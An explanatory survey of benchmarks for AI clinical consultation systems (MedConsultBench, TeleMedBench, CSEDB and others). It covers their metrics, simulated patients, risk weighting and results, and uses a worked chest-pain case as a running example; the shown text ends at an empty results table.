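# Evaluating AI clinical consultation systems with many metrics across hospital departments

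## What a consultation benchmark contains

An AI clinical consultation system is a program that questions a patient about a health complaint and proposes a diagnosis, a care plan or both. Many also write the medical record of the visit. Nearly all of these systems now run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to write replies. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists Ant Group's AQ and ChatGPT Health among the consumer products people already use for medical questions.

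A benchmark tests every system on the same set of patient cases and scores them all the same way. The larger medical benchmarks group their cases by hospital department, such as cardiology or paediatrics. A consultation is harder to score than an exam paper because it includes questions, a diagnosis, a plan, answers to the patient's worries and a written record, and a system can do some of these well and others badly.

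### One patient with chest pain

A 58-year-old man with high blood pressure might open a chat with an online clinic and type only that his chest has felt tight for forty minutes. The system has to find out the rest by asking.

Gulati, Levy and colleagues (2021), in the joint chest-pain guideline of seven American medical societies, recommend a focused history that covers the character and duration of the pain, any accompanying symptoms, and the patient's risk factors for heart disease. Pressure behind the breastbone that builds over a few minutes suggests that the heart is not getting enough blood. If it began at rest, it usually means acute coronary syndrome, the group of emergencies that includes heart attack. Sudden ripping pain that spreads to the back raises suspicion of a tear in the aorta. Sharp pain that gets worse with breathing in and lying flat is more typical of pericarditis,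 an inflammation of the sac around the heart.

Coverage is the simplest thing to score here. If a panel of doctors lists eight questions that this patient needs to be asked and the system asks six of them, it scores 75%. That score is a metric, a defined quantity computed from a system's performance. More specifically, it is a process metric, because it describes how the consultation went rather than its outcome. Other process metrics could record whether the system asked about immediate danger early, or how often it asked for something the patient had already told it.

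If he reports pressure that began while he was sitting down, with sweating, the diagnosis should now be suspected acute coronary syndrome. It is only "suspected" because nobody can confirm a heart attack over chat. A grader compares this diagnosis with the reference standard, the answer that the benchmark's makers treat as correct. Diagnostic accuracy is how often the two match. A finer metric would score the whole list of possible diagnoses, with more credit when the right one is near the top, or measure whether the list includes the aortic tear, which is less likely but deadly.

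The plan comes next. Gulati and colleagues recommend an ambulance, an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) within ten minutes of arrival, and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. They also warn doctors who see such a patient in an office not to delay his transfer to hospital to run the troponin test first. A system that books him a troponin test at a local laboratory for the afternoon has therefore given dangerous advice, but a grader who only checks which tests were ordered would still give it the mark for choosing the right one.

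The man may ask whether his wife could drive him. Late in the consultation, he also mentions that his pain eased after he took one of his brother's nitroglycerin tablets, and says that perhaps it can wait until tomorrow. According to the guideline, relief with nitroglycerin is not a valid diagnostic criterion, so a system that relaxes its advice at this point has made a serious error, even if everything it said earlier was correct. A benchmark can score whether the system answered each question and whether its plan stayed safe after he mentioned the tablet.

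### The written record

The last product is the medical note. The most common layout is the SOAP note, named for its four headings. According to StatPearls (2024), an online reference work for clinicians, the physician Larry Weed developed the format about half a century ago. A SOAP note for the man with chest pain might look like this:

| Heading | What belongs there | This patient |
|---|---|---|
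| Subjective | What the patient or a relative reports: the main complaint and its history, past illness, family and social history | Pressure behind the breastbone for 40 minutes, began at rest, with sweating; high blood pressure |
| Objective | Vital signs, examination findings, laboratory and imaging results | None: remote consultation, no examination or ECG |
| Assessment | The problem and its possible diagnoses, from most to least likely, with the reasoning | Suspected acute coronary syndrome; aortic tear less likely, no ripping pain |
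| Plan | Further tests, treatment, referral, advice to the patient | Ambulance to the emergency department now; ECG and troponin there |

Clinicians often confuse the first two headings. A symptom, such as stomach pain, is the patient's own account and goes under subjective, while a sign, such as tenderness when the doctor presses on the abdomen, goes under objective. An online system cannot physically examine this man, so if it writes "heart sounds normal" in his note, it has invented an examination. StatPearls points out a weakness in the layout, which has no set place for change over time. That is awkward for chest pain, because doctors repeat the ECG and the troponin test to see whether anything has changed.

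Documentation quality is how complete, faithful, organised and usable the record is. It is separate from diagnostic accuracy, since a note can have every heading in place and still record the wrong diagnosis. Benchmarks can also split documentation quality into separate metrics. Zhu and colleagues check whether 18 fields of each final note contain the right type of content, in the right place and format, regardless of whether that content is true or complete. A different metric penalises notes that contradict the conversation or contain fabrications.

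### From cases to a score

TeleMedBench, built by Zhu and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group, is a recent example of a complete benchmark. Of its 996 cases, 417 are real Chinese online consultations with identifying details removed, 317 come from case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The BMJ*, and 262 come from MedEdPORTAL, a collection of teaching cases in which an actor plays the patient.

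Each source of cases has drawbacks. Real records are closest to daily work, but privacy limits who may see them, and Ant Group is not sharing its 417. Published case reports are open to anyone, so a language model may have been trained on them, and journals prefer instructive cases to ordinary ones. Doctors can write new vignettes that no model has been trained on, but this takes time. *Evaluating large language models and agents in healthcare* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 256 studies, describes a panel of ten clinicians and practitioners that produced 314 questions across nine specialties.

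Each case then gets a department label. Some departments often have far more cases than others. *AI Hospital* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) used 506 Chinese medical records, including 180 from surgery and 153 from internal medicine but only 29 from paediatrics. Who assigns the label also matters. *ClinicalLab* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) took cases from each department's own hospital files, whereas some earlier datasets used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to sort them. When Yan and colleagues gave GPT-4 only a patient's main complaint, it chose the right department 61% of the time. It would presumably do better with the whole case, but the result still raises some concern about the labels it assigns.

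A consultation benchmark needs a patient for the system to talk to. A simulated patient is a program, usually another language model, that answers the system's questions from the written case. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Dialogue That Heals* that this removes the need for a person in every test conversation. Fan and colleagues divided each medical record between several programs. The "Patient" held the symptoms and history, the "Examiner" held the test results, and the system playing the doctor started with no information from the record. The patient program was meant to answer truthfully in everyday language, leave some things out unless asked, and raise worries. The team manually checked 50 conversations for each of four doctor systems and found the patient's replies faithful to the record in at least 98% of exchanges.

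Gaps in the record are a harder problem. If a system in AI Hospital orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the Examiner reports no abnormality. A system assessing the man in our example could therefore order a scan of his aorta and be told it was normal, even though he never had one. In TeleMedBench, a missing fact normally stays unknown. Each simulated patient also has an ordered list of questions and disclosures, with a cue for when to raise each one. In 180 of the 579 public cases, the person typing is a relative or other caregiver.

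The reference standard comes either from the original record or from a panel. Fan and colleagues used the record and asked doctors from the relevant departments to review a sample of 50. The doctors judged 94% of them correct. In the other cases, a system could lose marks for giving the right diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues had models from three companies draft the expected diagnosis, tests, medication, procedures, referral and follow-up, and at least two physicians then reviewed each case.

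A rubric turns that standard into a list of criteria, each worth a set number of points, that a grader marks as met, partly met or not met. For the chest-pain case, one criterion might be "tells the patient to call an ambulance now", worth five points, and another "asks whether the pain spreads to the back", worth two. The grader may be a doctor or a judge model, which is a language model that grades another system's output. In AI Hospital, the judge was GPT-4 in the role of "Chief Physician". It compared five parts of the doctor system's final report (symptoms, examinations, diagnosis, reasoning and treatment) with the original record and scored each from 1 to 4.

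Some benchmarks use cruder automatic measures, which count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text. These measures are inexpensive to run and repeatable, but they can give a high score to an answer that contradicts the reference. For example, "evidence of a heart attack" and "no evidence of a heart attack" share nearly all their words.

A total score combines several metrics into one number, and the way they are combined can greatly change the result. An average lets a strong result make up for a weak one. For example, a system that scores 90% on history, diagnosis and documentation but 10% on the safety of its plan averages 70%. A gate is a requirement that a system must pass whatever its other scores are. TeleMedBench has three gates, for clinical decisions, the quality of the consultation and the use of software tools such as the ordering system. A consultation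 counts as a success only if the system passes all three. On the public cases, the best system in the main comparison succeeded 23.4% of the time.

### Reliability and construct validity

Every score in a consultation benchmark has some degree of reliability, meaning how closely repeated or independent gradings of the same performance agree. If two cardiologists independently read the same hundred ECGs and agree on 95, their readings are reliable, though both may still be wrong about some of the 95.

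Construct validity is how well a score measures the ability or property it is named after. Body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height, is highly reliable because two nurses will compute the same value for the same patient. But it is a flawed measure of body fat, since it can classify a heavily muscled rower with very little fat as overweight. A count of questions labeled "history-taking skill" has the same weakness if a system can earn full marks by asking a long list of questions and ignoring the replies.

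### From exam papers to hospital departments

The first tests of language models in medicine mostly used exam questions because, as Chen and colleagues explain, licensing exams already existed in many countries, covered a great deal of medicine and came with agreed answers. In one study they cite, GPT-4 scored 61.6% on a Chinese exam dataset, against 71.6% for humans. Models tended to favour whichever multiple-choice answer came first. The format also left out most of what a doctor does, and it supplied a list of options that a doctor seeing a patient doesn't have.

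Two projects in 2024 broadened the testing. One was ClinicalLab, by Yan and colleagues. Its benchmark, ClinicalBench, has 1,500 real cases from leading Chinese hospitals, ten for each of 150 diseases, across 24 departments. In the first of eight tasks, the system chooses a department based on the patient's main complaint. Six written tasks follow: preliminary diagnosis, the evidence for it, alternative diagnoses, final diagnosis, principles of treatment, and details of treatment. The remaining task covers medical imaging. ClinicalBench tests the reasoning in a consultation but not the conversation, because the system reads the case file and never questions a patient.

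The project introduced four metrics:

- *Department win rate* awards points by rank within each department and averages them over departments. With 17 models in the test, first place earned 17 points and last place one.
- *Department instruction following rate* is the average of two figures: how often a model listed the requested number of departments, and how many of the names it gave were on the official list.
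- *Comprehensive diagnostic accuracy* is the share of cases in which both the department and the diagnosis were right.
- *Acceptability* multiplies comprehensive diagnostic accuracy by the average word-overlap and similarity score of the other written answers.

GPT-4 had the highest comprehensive diagnostic accuracy, 33.3%. It chose the right department in 61.5% of cases and the right final diagnosis in 54.2%. The product of those two rates is also 33.3%, about what one would expect if the two were independent. Its acceptability score was 11.4. This score comes from a formula, and no doctor judged whether the answers were acceptable, so it does not mean that a hospital could have used one answer in nine.

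AI Hospital added a conversation with the patient. Its benchmark, MVME (Multi-View Medical Evaluation), consists of the 506 records and the five-part grading by the Chief Physician. For comparison, Fan and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the full patient information at once. On diagnosis, reasoning and treatment, the systems that had to question the patient reached less than half of that performance. The models are long out of date, but the comparison explains why later benchmark makers put so much weight on questioning, which exam-style tests had left out by providing the facts upfront.

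Gong and colleagues compared earlier consultation benchmarks and found that two of them, AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD, scored task success but not skill in questioning the patient. The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 are broader than ClinicalBench and AI Hospital and use more metrics. *CP-Env* (2025) simulates a hospital, from triage and specialist consultation to diagnostic tests and meetings between departments. HealthBench and CSEDB, both from 2025, use detailed criteria from medical experts. *MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies 22 metrics across the consultation, from the first question to the patient's follow-up queries. However, it draws on consultations from 17 departments, seven fewer than ClinicalBench had two years earlier.

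## The case for scoring every step of the consultation

Qiao and colleagues write that a system can reach the right diagnosis "through aimless questioning", or follow a plausible diagnosis with a drug that this patient should not take. A benchmark that checks only the final diagnosis gives full marks in both cases. The team, from the Chinese delivery and services company Meituan, built MedConsultBench on the principle that each step of a consultation needs its own metrics.

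Suppose two systems question the man with chest pain. The first asks when the pain began, what it feels like and whether it spreads to his back. The second asks about his diet, his sleep and an old knee injury, then guesses acute coronary syndrome because he is 58 and has high blood pressure. Both reach the correct diagnosis, but the second would give the same answer to a man whose aorta is tearing, because it asks nothing that would distinguish the two conditions. A third system might ask all the right diagnostic questions and then advise the man to take another of his brother's nitroglycerin tablets without asking whether he takes sildenafil (Viagra). Taking the two drugs together can make blood pressure fall dangerously.

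Separate metrics also help a developer decide what to fix. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) scores diagnosis, treatment, choice of tests and efficiency separately because they "may change in different directions". It gives no credit for a shorter dialogue if the system shortened it by taking an incomplete history or missing the diagnosis.

### How MedConsultBench takes a case apart

The source data is 35,792 real online consultations from 17 departments, with identifying details removed. They average 13.1 messages, and each includes a department tag, a diagnosis and the drugs the doctor prescribed.

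Qiao and colleagues first split the conversations into "atomic information units", the smallest statements that still make sense alone, such as "fever for 3 days" or "no chest pain". A language model extracted the statements, a clustering program grouped similar ones, and clinicians reviewed the resulting list. Each unit has a category, such as symptom or past history, and a tag if it is a warning sign.

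Each diagnosis then gets a minimum necessary information set, a list of at most 12 units that doctors typically use to support it or rule it out. Candidate units come from past cases with the same diagnosis, guidelines and textbooks, and clinicians prune them. If a patient has two diagnoses, the target combines both sets.

The team treated the doctors' questions in much the same way, using a program to sort them into 100 clusters, or templates, such as time of onset, severity and medication history. It drew two more standards from the order in which doctors used the templates. One is a table of which question tends to follow which. The other is a set of precedence rules, under which a system should ask question A before question B if doctors did so in at least 80% of the sessions that contained both.

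The system asks the simulated patient one question per turn, for up to 20 turns. The simulator matches each question to the nearest template and releases only that template's facts. For example, asking the man when his pain started reveals the forty minutes but not his blood pressure. If a question fits none of the 100 templates, the simulator gives a stock deflection.

After the history, the system gives a ranked list of possible diagnoses with its reasons and then proposes a full drug regimen. Finally, the patient introduces a new constraint, such as being unable to afford a drug, and the system has to revise the plan. Zhu and colleagues point out that the patient in MedConsultBench raises concerns only in this last stage, while the patients in their own TeleMedBench raise them throughout.

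### The metrics, stage by stage

Twelve primary metrics feed an optional total score. Ten secondary metrics help to locate the cause of a failure.

| Stage | Primary metrics | Secondary metrics |
|---|---|---|
| History taking | Coverage of the necessary facts, with a bonus for speed; low-value information collected; information gain per turn; match with doctors' next question; question-order violations | How late the key facts came; repeated questions that brought nothing new |
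| Diagnosis | Core-diagnosis F1; ranking of the correct diagnoses, weighted by frequency and severity | F1 for the other diagnoses; a second ranking score; delay in naming a diagnosis once the evidence was there; quality of the reasoning; use of negative findings |
| Treatment | Plans free of serious safety errors; severe drug interactions; drugs that conflict with the patient's condition | None |
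| Follow-up | Questions answered in the right way; plans successfully revised | Concerns addressed; advice that helps the patient keep to the plan; shared decision-making |

Core-diagnosis F1 measures whether the system named the diagnoses that matter most. A core diagnosis is one that often goes with the patient's symptoms, or a rarer one that threatens life. The formula is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

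where TP is the number of core diagnoses the system named, FP the number of other diagnoses it named, and FN the number of core diagnoses it missed. F1 is 1 when the system names every core diagnosis and nothing else.

If acute coronary syndrome is the patient's only core diagnosis, a system that names it alone scores 1. A system that adds an aortic tear and pericarditis has one true positive and two false positives, so it scores 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. This is awkward because a careful doctor would keep those two additional diagnoses in mind. The ranking metric partly compensates, since extra diagnoses listed below the right one do not lower the ranking score.

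For question order, the formula is

violation rate = V / P

where P is the number of precedence rules and V the number the system broke. Skipping a question can count as breaking a rule. If the rule says to ask about warning signs before family history, and the system asks only about family history, it has committed a violation. If it asks about neither, it has not. The rate therefore mixes two faults, asking in the wrong order and failing to ask at all.

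Information gain measures how much each answer narrows the possibilities. After every turn, a small separate language model called DistilBERT reads the conversation and gives each candidate diagnosis a probability p. The uncertainty that remains is the Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is high when many diagnoses are about equally likely and zero when only one is left. The gain at turn t is

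gain(t) = max(0, H(t−1) − H(t))

and the metric is the average gain over all turns before the diagnosis. With logarithms to base 2, four equally likely diagnoses give an entropy of 2 bits. An answer that rules out two of them leaves 1 bit, a gain of 1.

The formula sets negative gains to zero so that a system isn't penalized when a sensible question gets a confusing answer. An odd side effect is that two conversations with the same starting and final entropy can get different scores. If entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.5 and then to 1, the average gain is 0.5 bits per turn. If it rises from 2 to 2.5 and then falls to 1, the average is 0.75.

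The team built a knowledge base of drug rules from labels, guidelines and prescription records, and clinicians reviewed it. The treatment metrics use it to measure the share of plans without a serious error, the share of drug pairs that interact severely, and the share of drugs that are unsuitable for the patient, for example because of kidney failure. In the follow-up stage, a revised plan succeeds if it meets the new constraint and keeps at least 90% of the original plan's quality, or 80% if no core diagnosis is involved.

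The secondary metrics are more specific. A key fact that the system never asks for counts as arriving on the last permitted turn. The diagnosis delay is the number of turns from when the necessary facts are available to when the system names the diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. Judge models grade more subjective qualities, such as whether the system presented more than one reasonable option.

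### Results for 19 models

Qiao and colleagues tested 19 language models, all from 2025 or earlier, and scored a sample of real doctors' sessions in the same way as a baseline. These are some of the results for the two strongest models and the weakest:

| Metric | Doctors' sessions | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.1 (high) | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain per turn | 0.283 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
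| Match with doctors' next question | 0.585 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Question-order violations (lower is better) | 0.013 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Core-diagnosis F1 | 0.735 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Plans free of serious safety errors | 0.949 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Drugs that conflict with the patient's condition (lower is better) | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Plans successfully revised | 0.814 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

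Gemini-3-Pro slightly outscored the doctors on diagnosis and nearly matched them on serious safety errors. The largest practical gap was in revising the plan. When the patient brought up cost, access or a preference, the best model produced an acceptable new plan 49% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the doctors.

In the team's main result, Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.76 when only the diagnosis counted, 0.64 when its questioning also had to meet the benchmark's standards, and 0.52 when safety and plan revision counted as well. With all these criteria included, GPT-5.1's score fell from 0.70 to 0.43, and the smaller Qwen3-32B's fell from 0.55 to 0.21.

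Qiao and colleagues read the fall as a count of hidden errors, cases that look right until someone checks the steps, but it is hard to take the numbers that literally. The table labels them "indicator averages", and an average also drops when harder tasks are included. The hidden errors listed for Gemini-3-Pro are 9.1% for history taking, 5.9% for safety and 5.8% for revision, which add up to 20.8%, less than the 24-point fall. So 0.52 shows that the model was weaker on the other steps than on diagnosis, but it may not mean that the model handled 52% of patients correctly.

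Models did better when they reasoned at length before answering. With longer reasoning, Gemini-2.5-Flash's core-diagnosis F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.68, its plan revision rose from 0.27 to 0.40, and its order violations fell from 0.25 to 0.17.

The paper also concludes that the models have distinct clinical "styles". This has some support, since DeepSeek-R1 covered the necessary facts best and GPT-5.1 proposed the fewest conflicting drugs. But Gemini-3-Pro led on nine of the twelve primary metrics, and the ten non-reasoning models rank in the same order on all twelve, apart from ties and one swapped pair. A single metric would have been almost as useful for ranking those ten.

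The paper acknowledges several limitations. Its simulated patient answers predictably, whereas real patients may misremember, panic or misunderstand the question. Judge models may prefer long or polite replies. The cases come from a limited set of departments in China, and drugs and medical practice differ elsewhere. The benchmark is also text-only, so it can't test physical examination or the reading of scans. The paper also warns that past consultations may contain gender or age bias, and that a high score does not justify letting a system practise without supervision.

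### What happens when the system has to ask

The best evidence for scoring questioning separately comes from comparing the same cases with and without it. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,387 exam questions and published diagnostic cases from 17 specialties into records with 24 fields. Fifteen models diagnosed each patient twice, first from the full record and then from only a short chart note and up to 20 turns of questioning a simulated patient.

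Every model got worse, by 13 to 39 percentage points. Kimi-K2.5, the best model in both settings, fell from 72% to 42%. Since the cases and correct answers were the same, the loss must come from the consultation. Accuracy was also 7 to 8 points lower when the simulated patient spoke like someone with little education than when a highly educated patient gave the same facts.

When Mohamed and colleagues allowed more turns, the models' questions became more relevant, but accuracy levelled off after 6 to 12 turns. The models that collected the most facts were not the most accurate either. Kimi-K2.5 drew out only 14% of the information in the record but diagnosed more cases correctly than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which drew out 30% and diagnosed 25% correctly. A metric that only counted facts would have ranked Claude higher. This supports MedConsultBench's use of short lists of necessary facts, as long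 as the lists contain the right ones.

The errors also came from more than one step. Reviewers examined 943 failed consultations by three of the models. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that the reviewers considered decisive. In 40%, it hedged or gave only general advice about tests, even after it had enough information to decide. Better questioning would help with the first kind of failure but not the second, and a diagnosis score alone doesn't show which one occurred.

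Some benchmarks focus on whether the system asked everything it should. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has more than 60,000 "must-ask" items for 5,200 invented patients. The items cover the symptom itself, warning signs, alternative diagnoses, medical history, lifestyle and the effect on daily life. The score is the weighted share of items that the system asked about.

Four models interviewed these patients for up to 12 turns. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, covering about 52% of the must-ask items, most of them by the ninth or tenth turn. GPT-5 started slowly, with under 30% covered by turn four, but kept improving. Qwen3-235B never covered much more than a third.

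In TeleMedBench, Zhu and colleagues found that models which asked more questions and gave longer replies tended to make better clinical decisions, but also made more statements that were moderately misleading or potentially harmful. The researchers caution that this is only a correlation, since longer replies contain more claims that can be wrong. Still, a benchmark that scored only the care plan would have missed these errors.

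### How closely the steps are connected

One metric could replace the rest if a good history reliably led to a good diagnosis and then to a safe prescription. *AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu et al., 2026) tested this with records from 437 intensive-care patients. Twelve models questioned simulated versions of these patients for up to 15 turns, then summarised the findings, made a diagnosis and chose drugs.

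The benchmark grades eight dimensions:

- interviewing skill
- coverage of information
- handling of unclear answers
- ethical and professional conduct
- clarity of explanations
- accuracy of the summary
- diagnosis and its reasoning
- medication safety and its justification

Each dimension starts at 5 points, and a judge model deducts points for specific faults. It deducts half a point for a repeated question or an unsafe drug, and a full point for a major gap in the history or for ignoring a patient's distress. The deductions for each type of fault are capped, so repeating one type of fault can't use up the whole score.

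GPT-5.5 came first overall and scored 4.99 for interviewing skill, but it left out the patient's past medical history in 93% of consultations and scored 2.48 for coverage. The interviewing score penalises faults in the questions a system asks, such as repetition or sudden changes of topic, but not the questions it leaves out. When a patient answered "I don't know" or "I'm not sure", each of the 12 models failed to follow up properly in about 90% of consultations or more.

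A single score can also hide unsafe prescriptions. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, had the second-best overlap with the drugs in the patients' records but the worst safety rate, with at least one unsafe drug in about 39% of cases. GPT-5 matched the recorded drugs less well but avoided unsafe ones in 91% of cases.

Niu and colleagues also looked at 190 cases in which the conversation had brought out enough information for a correct diagnosis. Diagnosis scores in these cases were 0.15 to 0.28 points higher than in the full set, but medication scores hardly changed. This suggests safe prescribing is a partly separate skill. However, the comparison isn't an experiment, and the 190 cases may have been easier to diagnose.

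Across all the consultations, no two of the eight dimensions had a correlation above 0.13, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper presents this as evidence that each dimension measures something different. That is plausible, but a noisy judge or scores nearly all close to 5 would also produce weak correlations. Realism is also a problem, because the models were told they were seeing outpatients in a clinic, while the records came from intensive care.

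*MedDDC-Eval* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from the Chinese technology company Baidu, provides a cleaner test because it separates the questioning from the diagnosis. Eight systems each took histories from 170 simulated patients. Each system then diagnosed the patients from the histories it had collected, and a fixed model, DeepSeek-V3, diagnosed them from the same histories.

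Changing only the model that read the history moved the diagnosis scores by 2.2 to 19 points. It also reversed the order of 5 of 28 pairs of systems on cases from hospital records, and 10 of 28 on cases from online consultations. A system that asks poor questions may therefore still get a high diagnosis score if it is good at guessing from a thin history.

Zhang and colleagues also compared how well each system covered the important questions with how well the fixed model could diagnose from the history that system collected. Across the eight systems, the correlation was 0.57 on hospital cases and 0.30 on online cases. Across individual consultations, it fell to 0.15 and 0.10. This may explain why the models in MedConsultBench rank so similarly on different metrics. Better models tend to do better on everything on average, even if good coverage in a single consultation is a weak predictor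 of a correct diagnosis.

Supporters of step-by-step scoring can cite these low correlations as proof that a diagnosis score is not enough. A sceptic can use the same correlations to argue that some of the questions counted as important may not be, since asking them has so little to do with reaching the diagnosis.

### Are doctors' habits a good standard?

The main objection to MedConsultBench is that it bases much of its standard for good questioning on what doctors usually do. Doctors on a busy online platform may skip questions because they are short of time, and a common order of questions may be only a custom. In those cases, a system would lose points for asking a better question than most doctors ask.

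In *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, researchers sent actors with the symptoms of diabetes to village clinics and township health centres in rural China. Over 97 visits, providers completed only 17% of the recommended questions and examinations, and 30% of the essential ones. Yet 80% of those who gave a diagnosis correctly identified diabetes. Systems tuned to a benchmark built from these visits would learn to skip most of the recommended questions and examinations.

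The same visits also support scoring each step, because only 34% of the treatment plans were fully correct. A test of diagnosis alone would have made this care look much better than it was. These were face-to-face visits in rural clinics, so the figures may not apply to doctors on Meituan's platform.

MedConsultBench builds doctors' habits into both its scoring and its simulated patient. The precedence rules come from the order in which doctors asked questions, and the next-question metric rewards a system for asking what they would probably have asked. Doctors' own sessions unsurprisingly do well on both. On core diagnoses, where guidelines and clinicians' review also shaped the standard, the doctors scored slightly below Gemini-3-Pro. The simulated patient reflects the same habits because an unusual but useful question may fit none of the 100 templates and get no answer.

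Qiao and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because the lists of necessary facts also drew on guidelines and textbooks, and clinicians decided what to keep. The clinicians agreed fairly well on which facts were essential (kappa 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They disagreed, for example, on whether a history of smoking is essential for diagnosing pneumonia or merely supports the diagnosis. When a guideline explicitly listed a disputed item, the team counted it as essential. Clinicians also had to approve the questions that count as a match with the doctors' next question. The precedence rules had no comparable check against guidelines.

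Doctors' questioning may also be worth learning from. Mohamed and colleagues had three resident physicians and five models question the same simulated patients in 60 difficult cases. The residents averaged 48% correct diagnoses in about 7 turns, and the models averaged 27% in about 12. Three residents are a very small sample, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, were no longer among the strongest. The residents also had to interpret the answers, so better questions may not fully explain their advantage.

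Other benchmarks avoid relying on habit. For MedDialogRubrics, a language model proposed must-ask items from medical guidelines, and an item stayed only if at least two of three experts voted to keep it. Researchers can hold human doctors to this kind of standard too. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, actors consulted doctors on Chinese online platforms, and the researchers counted how many of the recommended questions each doctor asked.

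Zhang and colleagues went further and dropped the requirement that questions follow a set order. Fifteen medical annotators drew up the reference questions, and only those with the highest importance rating counted towards the score. A system can ask them in any order and in its own words, and it needn't ask about anything the patient has already volunteered. The score still depends on the annotators' judgement about what matters, but a system no longer loses points just for ordering its questions differently from most doctors.

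## The case for risk-weighted criteria written by specialists

The metrics in MedConsultBench can locate an error in a consultation, but most of them don't measure how much harm it could do. An unweighted checklist takes off one mark whether a system fails to ask a man with chest pain about his family history, which probably does him no harm, or tells him to wait until tomorrow to get care, which could kill him.

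Some benchmark makers argue that each department's doctors should write the criteria and weight them by clinical risk. A cardiologist knows that relief with nitroglycerin does not rule out a heart attack, and a paediatrician knows that codeine can be dangerous for a child. Someone outside these specialties might omit both points.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) gives this argument some support. Its 1,100 tasks are based on cases in which a primary-care doctor consults a specialist, and experts rated 4,249 possible actions an average of three times each. The study tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools. Following their advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A list of forbidden actions would miss most of these errors, so the criteria also have to state what a safe answer must include, and writing them takes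 someone who knows the specialty.

### How CSEDB chose its metrics and weights

The Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark (CSEDB) is the most detailed attempt to score answers this way. *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Beijing company Medlinker built it with doctors from Chinese hospitals. The benchmark has 2,069 open-ended questions from 26 departments, covering about 1,100 diseases. Each question describes an invented patient, and the system replies once, in its own words.

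CSEDB has 30 metrics, 17 for safety and 13 for effectiveness. Seven senior clinicians proposed them with help from three specialists in medical data, starting from serious incidents and high-risk decisions in their own fields. Two language-model specialists checked that a program could measure each one.

The seven clinicians then independently rated the clinical risk of each metric from 1 to 5. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate the same items in several rounds until they broadly agree. They rated a metric again if the middle half of the scores spanned more than one point or if agreement was below 80%. After three rounds, they had reached consensus on all 30 metrics.

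The median rating determined the weight, but the conversion was different for safety and effectiveness:

| Median rating | Weight of a safety metric | Weight of an effectiveness metric |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 to 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 to just under 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3.5 to just under 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 to just under 3.5 | 1 | 1 |

Nine safety metrics have a weight of 5, including missed emergencies, lethal drug interactions, ignored severe allergies and missed suicide risk. No effectiveness metric has a weight above 3, not even the correct diagnosis of common diseases. If every metric had the same number of questions, safety would make up 69 of the 103 weight points, or about two-thirds of the total score. The share calculated from the published averages is almost exactly the same.

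Thirty-two specialists revised the questions and wrote the standards for grading the answers. Oncology had four, while dentistry, imaging, and thyroid and breast surgery had two each. In these four departments, agreement between the doctors rose from about 90% in the first round to at least 95.9% in the second. Each of the other 22 departments had only one specialist, so its standards depend heavily on one person's judgement.

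The seven clinicians, rather than the departments, set the weights. Their fields included oncology, psychiatry and urology but not cardiology, obstetrics or paediatrics. A department's specialists could drop a metric that did not apply to their field, but they could not change its weight. CSEDB therefore only partly follows the principle that each department's doctors should decide what matters.

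### How an answer becomes a score

Some CSEDB metrics allow only a score of 0 or 1. A system scores 0 on a question if it recommends a contraindicated drug, such as codeine for a child or an aminoglycoside antibiotic for a patient with very poor kidney function, and 1 if it respects the contraindication.

Other metrics give partial credit. A question can have several rules, each worth 1 to 5 points, and the score is

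score = Σr / Σs

where s is the number of points each rule is worth and r the number the answer earned. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about medication for a patient with chronic kidney disease, with three rules worth 5, 4 and 3 points. A system that identifies only the main contraindication earns 5 of the 12 points, a score of 0.417.

The total score is a weighted average over all the questions:

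total = Σ(w × score) / Σw

where w is the weight of the metric that the question belongs to. Suppose the kidney question has a weight of 3 and the system also scores 0 on a missed emergency with a weight of 5. Its total for the two questions is (3 × 0.417 + 5 × 0) / 8 = 0.156. Without weights it would be 0.208.

Wang and colleagues call the two groups of metrics in CSEDB the "safety gate" and the "effectiveness gate", but a system can make up for a fatal error with good answers elsewhere. Gates in TeleMedBench are stricter, because failing one means failing the consultation.

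The weights also run from 1 for reversible harm to 5 for an immediate threat to life, so one life-threatening error counts as much as five errors that cause reversible harm. The panel rated how serious each kind of error was but never voted on that trade-off, which arises because the formula treats the ratings as quantities.

### Results for six models from mid-2025

Wang and colleagues tested six models in May and June 2025. The average total score was 57.2%, with 54.7% for safety and 62.3% for effectiveness. Scores were 13.3% lower on high-risk questions (weight 4 or 5) than on the rest. MedGPT, Medlinker's own model, came first by a wide margin, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored so low that it pulled down every average.

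In the preprint, Wang and colleagues give each model's score on every metric. These are some of the results for the other four models:

| Metric | Weight | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
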